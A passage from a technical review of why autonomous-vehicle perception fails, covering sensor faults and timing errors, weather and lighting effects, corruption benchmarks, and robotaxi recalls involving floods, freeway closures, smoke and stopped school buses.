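In this taxonomy, software faults occur in the sensor's firmware, before the data reach the neural network. If a camera's image processor fails, it may deliver wrong colours or only the upper half of a frame. If a LiDAR loses data packets, the point cloud has an empty sector, and any pedestrian in that sector is missing from the data.

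A frozen camera is harder to recognise because it keeps delivering its last good frame, which looks normal but is out of date. If the car is travelling at 20 metres a second and the camera freezes for one second, the detector still reports a pedestrian at 50 metres who is now only 30 metres away.

Unsynchronized sensor clocks cause a subtler error. Sensor fusion treats measurements with the same timestamp as simultaneous. If the LiDAR data are late, a moving object appears in different places in the image and the point cloud. The mismatch equals the object's speed relative to the sensors multiplied by the delay and, unlike the error from a rotation, does not grow with distance.

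*Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) reports that three roadside cameras lined up best with the LiDAR after correction for delays of 30, 50 and 65 milliseconds. In that time, a car at 20 metres a second travels between 0.6 and 1.3 metres, while a walking pedestrian moves less than 10 centimetres. Poor timing therefore harms the detection of fast traffic most.

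Longer delays can make objects disappear from the output. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), delaying a LiDAR stream by five frames moved the predicted boxes towards the objects' past positions and made the detector miss some objects altogether. The delay was deliberate, but a faulty sensor that delivered its data equally late would have the same effect.

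Vehicle networks often synchronise their clocks to within a microsecond, but this does not help if a sensor timestamps its data too late. Timing problems also affect research data. Wan and colleagues had to test LiDAR–camera fusion on a different dataset because the two sensors in their roadside recordings were imperfectly aligned in time.

### Synergistic: faults that occur together

A small crack in a lens may do little harm on a dry day, but if it lets in humid air, water can condense inside the lens when the temperature drops. The crack and the droplets then both bend and scatter light, and the distortion changes as the moisture spreads or evaporates. A mechanic who inspects the car in a warm workshop may find only the crack because the water has already evaporated.

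Possenti and colleagues give similar examples for LiDAR and radar. A worn scanning mechanism combined with fog can cause intermittent blind spots in a LiDAR. Heat can slightly deform a radar's housing and redirect its beam. Near reflective surfaces, the radar may then register ghost targets that appear only at certain temperatures.

Combined sensor faults, such as a crack and condensation, can resemble ordinary changes in the scene, such as patchy fog or heavy traffic. A monitor that looks for single faults may miss the combination because neither fault alone crosses its alarm threshold. Testing each fault separately can also underestimate their combined effect. If a crack raises the miss rate by two percentage points and condensation raises it by three (hypothetical figures), together they may raise it by much more than five.

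The examples combine single faults theoretically, so they show what could happen but not how often it does. Miller (2026), in *Jaguar recalls over 93K Range Rovers due to water pooling*, reported that water collected around the rearview camera in production cars, although that camera feeds the driver's display rather than a learned function.

### Injecting faults into recorded data

Possenti and colleagues released an open-source toolkit that adds faults to recorded driving data, so that engineers do not have to wait for every combination of cracks, dirt and drift to occur naturally. It contains 94 routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. Faults that vary in strength have four severity levels, from mild to extreme.

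The user selects a fault and the range of frames in which it should occur. For a late data stream, the four severity levels correspond to delays of one, two, four and eight frames, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for a camera or LiDAR running at ten frames a second. Gradual faults, such as an ageing laser, can grow from mild to extreme during the recording. The toolkit labels every altered frame with the fault, the affected part of the sensor and the severity, so researchers can check whether a monitor raised the alarm at the right moment. Each frame receives at most one fault from the catalogue, so combined faults are limited to nine ready-made routines.

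The paper shows one camera image, one LiDAR point cloud and one radar scan altered by a selection of severe faults, but it does not measure the resulting detector errors. For several of these faults, the researchers tried 100 random patterns and chose the one with the most visible effect. They did not calibrate the severity levels against real damaged sensors, so "severe" mud in the toolkit may be less or more severe than the mud in Nevada. They advise treating any results as evidence of a system's sensitivity, not as safety figures.

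Other researchers use similar methods because real recordings of degraded sensors are scarce. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds artificial dirt, water blur and scratches to camera images. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) imitates a partly blocked LiDAR by removing points at random across the whole scene. This is a poor model of mud, which blocks particular directions. Mud covering half the sensor's window may remove every point on a nearby pedestrian, whereas removing half the points at random leaves about half of them.

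### What sensor fusion can and cannot remedy

Sensor fusion works best when only one sensor fails. For example, radar can still measure the distance to a car when low sun blinds the camera. Mud that covers several sensors at once can remove this protection, even in a design like BMW's, which uses a two-out-of-three rule for braking.

Adding a sensor can also reduce precision in some conditions. When Wan and colleagues combined an ordinary camera with a thermal one, average precision rose from 49.9 to 53.3 at night but fell from 63.0 to 59.9 in daylight. The combination still found more pedestrians both by day and by night.

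Fusion can also hide a failing sensor. If the network gradually relies less on a dirty camera, the car may continue to drive well, and nobody may notice that the lens needs cleaning. The weakness becomes apparent only when the LiDAR fails too. Possenti and colleagues therefore argue that vehicles need separate fault diagnosis to identify which sensor has degraded and why.

Calibration and timing faults are the hardest for fusion to handle because each sensor appears to work correctly on its own, so there is no basis for giving either one less weight. If each sensor detects objects separately and the system combines the results by vote, a rotated LiDAR can corrupt only its own vote, but in a network that merges raw camera and LiDAR data, the same rotation can corrupt the combined result.

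Training on randomly rotated data can make such a network much more tolerant of misalignment. After Xia and colleagues trained SpotNet on LiDAR data with random rotations, its F1 score on misaligned data at 200 to 300 metres rose from 0.360 to 0.789, while its score on well-aligned data fell only from 0.804 to 0.794. The test used rotations of the same size as the training, so it does not show how well the network would perform with larger rotations.

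Their network also estimates the rotation, so the software can correct the stored values while the car is driving. However, a wrong estimate could introduce a new error. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) proposes a protocol that uses confidence to decide whether to apply a correction. Both methods address the sensors' position but do not correct timing errors.

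## Weather, light, distance and occlusion

Even a clean, well-aligned sensor can miss a pedestrian if too little signal reaches it. Fog and darkness weaken the signal across the whole scene, while distance and occlusion reduce the part that comes from the pedestrian.

### Fog

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so the share that gets through falls exponentially:

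transmitted share = exp(−α × distance)

The attenuation coefficient α describes how dense fog is. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which about 5% of the light remains, or roughly 3/α. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark for driving models, simulates three grades of fog in LiDAR data with the settings 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06. If these are values of α per metre, they correspond to visibilities of about 600, 150 and 50 metres.

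In fog, light from a pedestrian 50 metres away crosses that distance once to reach a camera, but a LiDAR pulse crosses it twice, so the exponent in its attenuation doubles. This assumes that fog weakens laser light as much as visible light.

| Pedestrian at 50 m | Visibility 150 m (α = 0.02) | Visibility 50 m (α = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast in the camera image, compared with clear air | exp(−1) = 37% | exp(−3) = 5% |
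| Strength of the LiDAR echo, compared with clear air | exp(−2) = 14% | exp(−6) = 0.25% |
| Distance at which the echo would be equally weak in clear air | 136 m | about 1,000 m |

The last row follows from the inverse-square law for LiDAR echoes. A LiDAR that can detect this pedestrian at up to 200 metres in clear air would still detect them in the lighter fog, but not in the denser one. Visibility in the denser fog is a third of that in the lighter fog, but the echo is about 55 times weaker.

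Droplets close to the LiDAR reflect some light straight back, creating points in empty air. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) notes that fog and snow can therefore cause false positives in LiDAR detectors, whereas camera detectors tend to miss objects. Discarding all weak echoes would remove much of this clutter, but also the echoes from distant pedestrians.

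Radar works much better in fog. At 77 gigahertz, its waves are about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through almost unweakened.

### Rain, snow and wet roads

Raindrops and snowflakes are larger than fog droplets and much further apart, so one LiDAR beam may hit a drop or flake while the next hits none. *WILD SAM* (2026) describes a common fog simulator that applies scattering and attenuation, and a snowfall simulator that calculates which particles block each beam. Heavy rain also weakens radar signals somewhat, because large drops are close in size to the radar's wavelength.

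Real snow does not always lower a detector's score. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) evaluated LiDAR detection on two datasets recorded in snow and found that accuracy consistently rose with snow intensity. Falling snow added noise, but vehicles in heavier snow also returned many more points. Yang and Bos suspect that settled snow enlarged the cars and gave them a matt surface, which scatters laser light in all directions, whereas shiny paint reflects much of it away from the sensor. Sorting these recordings by snow intensity alone would give the misleading impression that snowfall improves perception.

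A wet road can act as a mirror. It reflects LiDAR pulses and headlight beams forwards, away from the car, so the road surface returns fewer points and looks darker to the camera. It also shows reflections of lamps and vehicles that a detector may mistake for real ones. Stopping distances are longer on a wet road, so the car needs to recognise obstacles earlier even though they are harder to recognise.

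### Darkness and glare

A camera depends on light from outside, so in darkness each cell of its image sensor collects little light and random noise makes up a larger share of the reading. Brightening the image also amplifies the noise. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Headlights help mainly at short range, because their light spreads out with distance and low beams point downwards.

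Glare from the low sun or an oncoming headlight can saturate part of a camera's sensor. The cells there all record the same maximum value, so a pedestrian in that part of the image has no outline. LiDAR works well at night because it emits its own light, although bright sunlight adds noise to its receiver. Radar uses radio waves, so it does not depend on visible light.

### Distance and occlusion

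When the distance to an object doubles, the object appears half as wide and half as high, so it covers a quarter as many pixels. The number of LiDAR points falls in the same way, because the beams spread out at fixed angles. For example, if a LiDAR's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall returns about 56 points at 25 metres, 14 at 50 metres and three or four at 100 metres. If a parked car hides the lower half of the pedestrian's body, only two points may remain at 100 metres, which is too few to tell a person from a post.

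The table compares how each condition affects the three types of sensor.

| Condition | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses range, gains false points | Hardly affected |
| Rain or snow in the air | Streaks and small hidden patches | Blocked beams, false points | Some loss of range in heavy rain |
| Darkness | Noise and blur | Hardly affected | Unaffected |
| Low sun | Overexposed areas | More background noise | Unaffected |
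| Distance | Fewer pixels | Fewer and weaker points | Weaker echoes, neighbouring objects merge |
| Van in front of a pedestrian | Hidden part missing | Hidden part missing | Mostly hidden, though some echoes may pass under the van |

Radar looks the most robust in this table, but it measures direction coarsely and provides little information about shape. A car that relied on radar alone in fog might detect something ahead but be unable to distinguish a person from a metal drain cover.

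### Recognising a stop sign in time

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested whether detectors recognise a stop sign early enough for the car to stop. The researchers, most of them from the US standards institute NIST, used this formula, with speed in km/h and distance in metres:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time / 3.6 + speed² / (250 × friction)

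At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a vehicle's calculated stopping distance is 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (friction 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (friction 0.25). The simulated tests used a fixed limit of 25.55 metres, for a dry road.

In the CARLA driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 48 km/h while five detectors processed the camera images. Each detector gave a score for "stop sign", and scores below 0.20 counted as zero. The mean of the five scores had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, and then stay at or above that level. The researchers also recorded the standard deviation of the scores to measure how much the detectors disagreed.

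The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of occlusion, which gave 972 scenarios. A second set added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more obstacles. Many scenarios caused no difficulty. Among the weather settings, dense fog and a low sun had the greatest effect, and disagreement was highest when dense fog coincided with darkness. The following cases show how late recognition could be:

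| Scene | Mean score at 25.55 m | Where the mean reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, nothing in front of the sign | Above 0.75 | Well before 25.55 m |
| Clear day, parked ambulance partly in front | About 0 | Below 13.55 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | About 0 | 12.55 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
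| Dusk with extreme rain and fog, tree partly in front | 0.70 | Briefly at 19.55 m, lastingly at 8 m |

The ambulance accounts for most of the delay. It postponed recognition to about 13 metres on a clear day, and adding night, rain and fog delayed it by only another metre or two. On the rainy night, the mean score climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, then fell to 0.55 three metres later. A car that had begun to brake might then have released the brakes.

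Vassilev and colleagues repeated the test twice with a real car and a person standing partly in front of the sign. At about 16 km/h, the mean score stayed high from 28 to 12 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 40 km/h, the mean score was zero until the car was closer to the sign than its stopping distance of 19 metres. During that time, all five detectors agreed because none had found the sign, so a monitor that raises an alarm only when detectors disagree would not have raised one.

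Two drives are too few to show how often this happens. CARLA also simplifies weather and produces images without motion blur. The detectors were trained on general photographs, so a production system trained on traffic scenes might do better. The rain scenarios also use the dry-road limit, which is lenient. If friction fell to 0.25, recognition at 25.55 metres would come about 25 metres too late.

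### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

In 2026, Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, began adding "robustness layers" to its standard track tests. Each layer varies one aspect of a test to make it more like real traffic. Some affect perception, through darkness (1 lux), glare, rain, fog, dirt, or traffic signs and other clutter around the target. Others vary the target's speed, position or heading and mainly test the car's decision-making.

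Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measured how these layers affect a car's sensors. They fitted a saloon car with a production-grade camera behind the windscreen and a long-range radar in the front grille. Robots drove the car towards a target vehicle, and satellite positioning recorded the true distance to within two centimetres. The researchers counted how often each sensor detected the target in every 10-metre band out to 150 metres, and measured the errors in position and speed.

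Darkness had the largest effect. In the dark, the camera detected the target clearly less often than in the standard tests and misjudged its distance and speed more. A change in the target's heading also lowered the camera's detection rate between 100 and 150 metres and increased its distance errors at closer range. The layers hardly affected the radar, apart from small position errors in a few tests. In most tests with a crossing car, neither sensor detected the target early enough for a comparison, because both mainly covered the area straight ahead.

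Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by tuning the control software rather than buying better sensors. That conclusion applies only to the layers they tested on the track, and the results come from a single camera and a single radar. The study left out rain and fog because manufacturers are to demonstrate performance in those conditions with data from public roads, but the researchers expect weather to have a significant effect.

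### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

In tests by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), more light on a pedestrian did not always make detection easier. For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night, with street lighting of 0, 10 or 20 lux. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips help drivers recognise human movement.

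The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists how much speed each car lost on average with low beams:

| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
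| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one, and in that run it slowed by more than 80%. Detection was therefore physically possible despite the clothing.

It is unclear why the other two cars failed with the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the detectors may have seen separate bright segments instead of a human figure. If so, the problem is closer to distribution shift than to poor visibility, since plenty of light reached the camera but the pattern was unfamiliar. Overexposure is another possibility, because reflective material sends headlight beams straight back to the car. However, the Mazda responded better to the jacket than to black clothing on an unlit road, which suggests that overexposure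 is not the full explanation. Engineers could distinguish between the two explanations by inspecting the raw camera images.

Standard tests may have contributed to the problem. In the usual IIHS test, the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned the second-best rating at night. Kidd and Spivey warn that such fixed test dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their systems too narrowly. Their study had at most three runs for each combination of scenario, lighting and clothing, so the percentages in the table could easily change with more runs.

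The strips in that study were on black fabric, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. The motoring organisation AAA tested a full high-visibility outfit of this kind in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). On an unlit track at 40 km/h, a 2024 Honda Accord avoided a dummy in ordinary clothing in two of five runs but did not react in any of the five runs with the high-visibility outfit. A 2025 Toyota Camry stopped every time with either outfit, and a Chevrolet Malibu avoided the dummy once in ordinary clothing and three times in the high-visibility outfit. In daylight, the outfit did not worsen performance. Cars as a whole are getting better at night. The four models tested avoided the dummy in ordinary clothing in 60% of runs, compared with none in 2019.

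### Corruption benchmarks

Researchers can add artificial weather to recorded data, much as the toolkit by Possenti and colleagues adds sensor faults. In a corruption benchmark, they apply each effect at several levels of severity and test a detector on every version. Because the scene stays the same, the existing labels remain valid and any change in the score comes from the added effect.

KITTI-C, a 2023 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, set the pattern for robustness benchmarks in 3D detection. According to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), it applies 27 types of corruption to camera and LiDAR data at five levels of severity. Robo3D, from the same year, focuses on LiDAR and, according to *OmniLiDAR* (2026), covers weather, external disturbances and internal sensor failures.

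With only five levels, a benchmark cannot locate the point at which a detector begins to fail. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, increased each effect in steps of 2.5% until the detector's output changed, and averaged this first point of failure over 100 images. They tested seven effects, five of which appear here with three of their four detectors:

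| Effect | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0% | 61.1% | 54.2% |
| Rain | 62.1% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| Snow | 36.5% | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| Brightening | 100% | 25.0% | 16.5% |
| Darkening | 98.8% | 90.5% | 88.5% |

Pettersen and Zhu treat such figures as a guide to safe operation. For example, they call it dangerous to rely on Faster R-CNN in fog above 70%. But a limit based on an average is too lenient, because many images fail before the average is reached. The standard deviation for Faster R-CNN in fog was 18 percentage points. The method also compares the detector with its own output on the clear image, so a pedestrian the detector misses in both the clear and degraded images does not count as a failure.

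Some of the results reflect the artificial weather effects more than the detectors. The detectors' confidence fell sharply between 0% and 2.5% snow, then rose again as the snow became heavier. In rain, it dropped suddenly at about 40% and 60%. All the detectors reacted at the same points, so Pettersen and Zhu attribute the jumps to the software that draws the weather. *DRIVE-C* (2026) also points to difficulties with severity levels. Its baseline model's estimates of image degradation correlated fairly well with the severity of underexposure (0.77) but only weakly with that of snow (0.29).

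Real weather also combines several effects. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground to the KITTI images in 4,201 combinations. They recorded the combinations in which each of three detectors reached an F1 score of at least 0.65 for vehicles. YOLO11s had the best score in clear conditions, 0.782, and reached 0.65 in 3,007 combinations. RT-DETR-L scored 0.699 in clear conditions and reached 0.65 in only 489 combinations.

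The order of the two detectors reversed in one combination, half-strength fog (visibility of about 100 metres) and the lowest light level. YOLO11s scored 0.643 and failed, while RT-DETR-L scored 0.667 and passed. When Li and colleagues used the measured limits of one detector to predict whether another would pass, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong. A developer who changes detectors therefore has to measure the weather limits again.

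### Artificial and real bad weather

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests five detectors, trained on clear daytime images, on real photographs taken in bad weather and at night. The table shows the loss in average precision relative to the clear-weather score, as a range across the five detectors. The middle column gives the average over cars, buses, lorries and pedestrians.

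| Real condition | Loss, all four classes | Loss, pedestrians only |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Night | 50–63% | 35–49% |

Night was by far the worst condition in this study, whereas darkening was among the mildest effects in Pettersen and Zhu's experiment. The results differ partly because the studies measure different things and partly because a darkened daytime photograph is physically different from one taken at night. Darkening reduces all the pixel values but leaves most outlines intact, while a night photograph also contains sensor noise, motion blur, glare from lamps and areas that no light reaches.

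In fog, the score for pedestrians fell by around a tenth, but the average looks reassuring because better scores for buses offset this, and the fog images contained only 23 buses. The clear and bad-weather images came from different datasets, so differences in roads and cameras also affect the losses. The bad-weather dataset, ACDC, includes matching views in normal conditions, and testing on those as well would have shown how much of the loss was due to weather.

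Results also differ because the label "fog" covers a wide range of visibility. DENSE, a dataset from northern Europe, contains real fog with visibilities from 20 to 100 metres. By the exponential law, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps about 22% of their contrast when visibility is 100 metres and less than 0.1% when it is 20 metres. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a single confidence threshold for all weather could not keep the miss rate within a limit of 20% on the fog images of DAWN, another real dataset. Separate thresholds for each type of weather met the limit but produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image, depending on the conditions, and a detector with a rate anywhere near 117 would be unusable in a braking system.

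Developers cannot directly convert the severity of artificial weather at which a detector fails into a visibility or rainfall limit for the road. They would first have to calibrate the artificial effect against recordings made in measured weather. Li and colleagues do not establish whether their limits hold in natural weather on new routes.

Artificial weather has proved more useful for training. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) reports that adding simulated snow to the training data improved LiDAR detection in snow, especially when combined with real snow recordings. *WILD SAM* likewise improved detection in real bad weather by mixing simulated and real data. The evidence for cameras is weaker. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025), training on generated weather images helped Faster R-CNN slightly but did not clearly help the YOLO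 detectors. Pettersen and Zhu also found that too much training on artificial weather can make a detector less robust again.

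## Unusual roads, objects and traffic situations

A car can also fail in daylight and clear air, because its developers had few or no examples of the scene ahead. Such a situation is unusual for that particular system, even if human drivers find it ordinary. A school bus with its stop arm out is a daily sight in Austin, but a system trained only in Munich would never have met one. Unusual situations fall into four groups:

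- An unknown object belongs to none of the classes that the detector learned, such as a sofa on a motorway. The detector may report nothing, or assign the sofa to the wrong class.
- A known object can appear in an unfamiliar place or state. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described an example in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). In rare cases, a car that had stopped right beside a person lying on the ground could stop detecting that person and drive off.
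- The surface or layout of a road can change, for example through flooding or roadworks.
- Ordinary elements can combine in a rare way. In January 2026 a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

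Unusual traffic situations have no sharp boundary with ordinary ones. A child running out between parked cars is foreseeable near a school at drop-off time, and it is rare only in data that contain few school drop-offs.

### Seeing, interpreting and acting

Suppose a car drives into deep water on a flooded road. If its perception system classified the road as dry, the car failed to detect the flood. If it detected the water but classified it as a puddle, it failed to interpret it correctly. If it estimated that the water was too deep and the planner drove on anyway, it failed to act on that estimate. More training images of floods might help with the first failure but not the third.

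Engineers can tell perception failures from planning failures by replaying the recording with ground truth in place of the perception output. The error arose in perception if the planner now stops, and in the planner if it still drives on. A purely end-to-end model has no perception output to replace, so this test does not work on it.

Outsiders rarely have such recordings. Their best source is the safety recall report, in which a US manufacturer tells NHTSA about the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update or a new limit on where the car may drive. Waymo and Zoox left the field for the cause blank in all four reports behind the cases below, although they explained the cause elsewhere in two of them. Neither company stated in any of the four whether the software at fault was a trained model or a set of hand-written rules.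 The reports can therefore indicate which stage of the driving chain failed, but not whether the failure was in a learned function.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. TTNews reports that this happened in San Antonio, where Waymo then temporarily suspended its service.

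Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the event, it had already used weather-related controls and map changes to bar them from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This interim remedy narrows the ODD but does not change how the cars respond to water. The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

The car had detected the water, so the evidence suggests that the failure came after detection. Either the system underestimated the danger or the planner continued despite it, and Waymo does not specify which. The defect affects only higher-speed roads, where the car "may slow but not stop". The report does not explain why, but one possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous.

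### Water depth, ice, potholes and missing markings

A car has difficulty judging whether a flood is passable because its sensors do not measure the water's depth. A camera captures only the surface of muddy water, and smooth water reflects most LiDAR pulses away from the car. Ten centimetres of water can look the same as sixty. A car could in principle estimate the depth by comparing the waterline with road heights stored in its map, provided the map is accurate and the flood has not washed the road away.

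Low friction is even harder to see, because a thin film of ice is transparent and resembles damp asphalt. At 72 km/h, a car needs about 25 metres to stop on dry asphalt, 68 on packed snow (friction coefficient 0.3) and 204 on ice (0.1). The car can measure friction through its tyres, but only when they start to slip. At a steady speed on a straight road, the tyres transmit so little force that ice and dry asphalt are hard to tell apart. The planner therefore has to set a speed before the car can measure friction, using indirect evidence such as air temperature or reports from vehicles ahead.

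Potholes often become visible to a car's camera too late for the car to respond. For example, a five-megapixel camera with an 81-degree view might be mounted 1.4 metres above the road. In its image, a pothole half a metre long covers about one row of pixels at a distance of 30 metres, and four or five rows at 15 metres. At 72 km/h, the car travels those last 15 metres in three quarters of a second. If rain has filled the hole, the image shows only a small puddle.

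When snow covers lane markings or traffic has worn them away, the model must infer the lane from kerbs, other vehicles or a stored map. After roadworks, the model may instead detect too many lines, because the old ones can remain visible beside the new ones. In Germany, temporary yellow markings override the white ones, so a system that detects every line but does not apply this rule will steer the car wrongly.

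Better training can teach a model to use weak cues, such as the sheen of a wet patch or the tracks of earlier cars. If the image contains no such cue, the car must slow down or get the information from another source.

### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks can also make a stored map wrong, because a lane that the map shows as open now lies behind cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones:

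| Date (2026) | Place | Entries | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past a ramp closure sign |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Drove past ramp closure signs |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between the cones that closed a lane |

After the Phoenix events, Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of closures. The Bay Area events followed a month later, and the committee restricted freeway driving again. In June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

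The Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the signs, which suggests an error in perception or interpretation. For the Bay Area, Waymo says the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error, and the report does not give the number of cars that made each. New software addresses both errors by recognising construction zones better, giving them higher priority among freeway hazards and slowing the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and to give remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one.

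All cars capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June, but the problem returned. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November. The state cited three cars that entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a highway (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, the only remedy so far, and recalled 4,488 vehicles.

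These counts are not enough to tell whether the June update helped. The fleet had grown, and nobody can calculate the failure rates before and after the update without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. The incidents are also far from independent. Twelve of the first 13 fell on two days, probably because every car runs much the same software and can repeat the same mistake at the same kind of closure until the company intervenes.

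### Smoke at a fire scene

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene where emergency crews were working. The scene had no traffic cones. Zoox reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and the crews placed cones across two of the three lanes.

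Zoox reviewed its records for similar events and found none. It recalled all 105 of its cars, had them avoid active fires as an interim measure, and released a software update on 15 July, 25 days after the event. The report describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This wording mainly suggests a perception failure, but the car may also have detected the smoke and responded poorly. The hard braking suggests that the car recognised some obstacle late, but Zoox does not identify it.

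Smoke degrades camera and LiDAR data much as fog does, but a human driver who sees thick smoke over a street expects a fire and firefighters behind it, even if neither is visible. A car that treats smoke only as poor visibility may slow down but still enter the scene if it has no more familiar cue, such as traffic cones.

Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, a week before the recall, the top US road safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other first responders.

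### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo identified the first known case, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. The regulator, NHTSA, opened its inquiry on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

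In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus. Its software had long included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car off to clear the path.

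The cars had reacted to the bus, so they probably detected it. The error was in the prediction and in the planner, which ranked clearing the way above staying stopped. Companies often use trained models for prediction, but Waymo does not say whether the method it changed was one. Since the update that Waymo installed by 17 November 2025, the planner no longer uses that ranking. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

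In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished the update. The Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a pupil was crossing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

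At least one of them had a different cause from the one in the recall report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation agency, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin on the clear morning of 12 January. The car stopped for an oncoming bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The car had been right to stop, and the decisive error was the human assistant's. The incident still shows that the system was uncertain about a scene it had to judge and had no safeguard against a wrong answer.

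Waymo filed another recall in November 2026 for a similar symptom. Its cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers reports that Waymo had corrected this with a software update before it filed the recall.

### Datasets of rare situations

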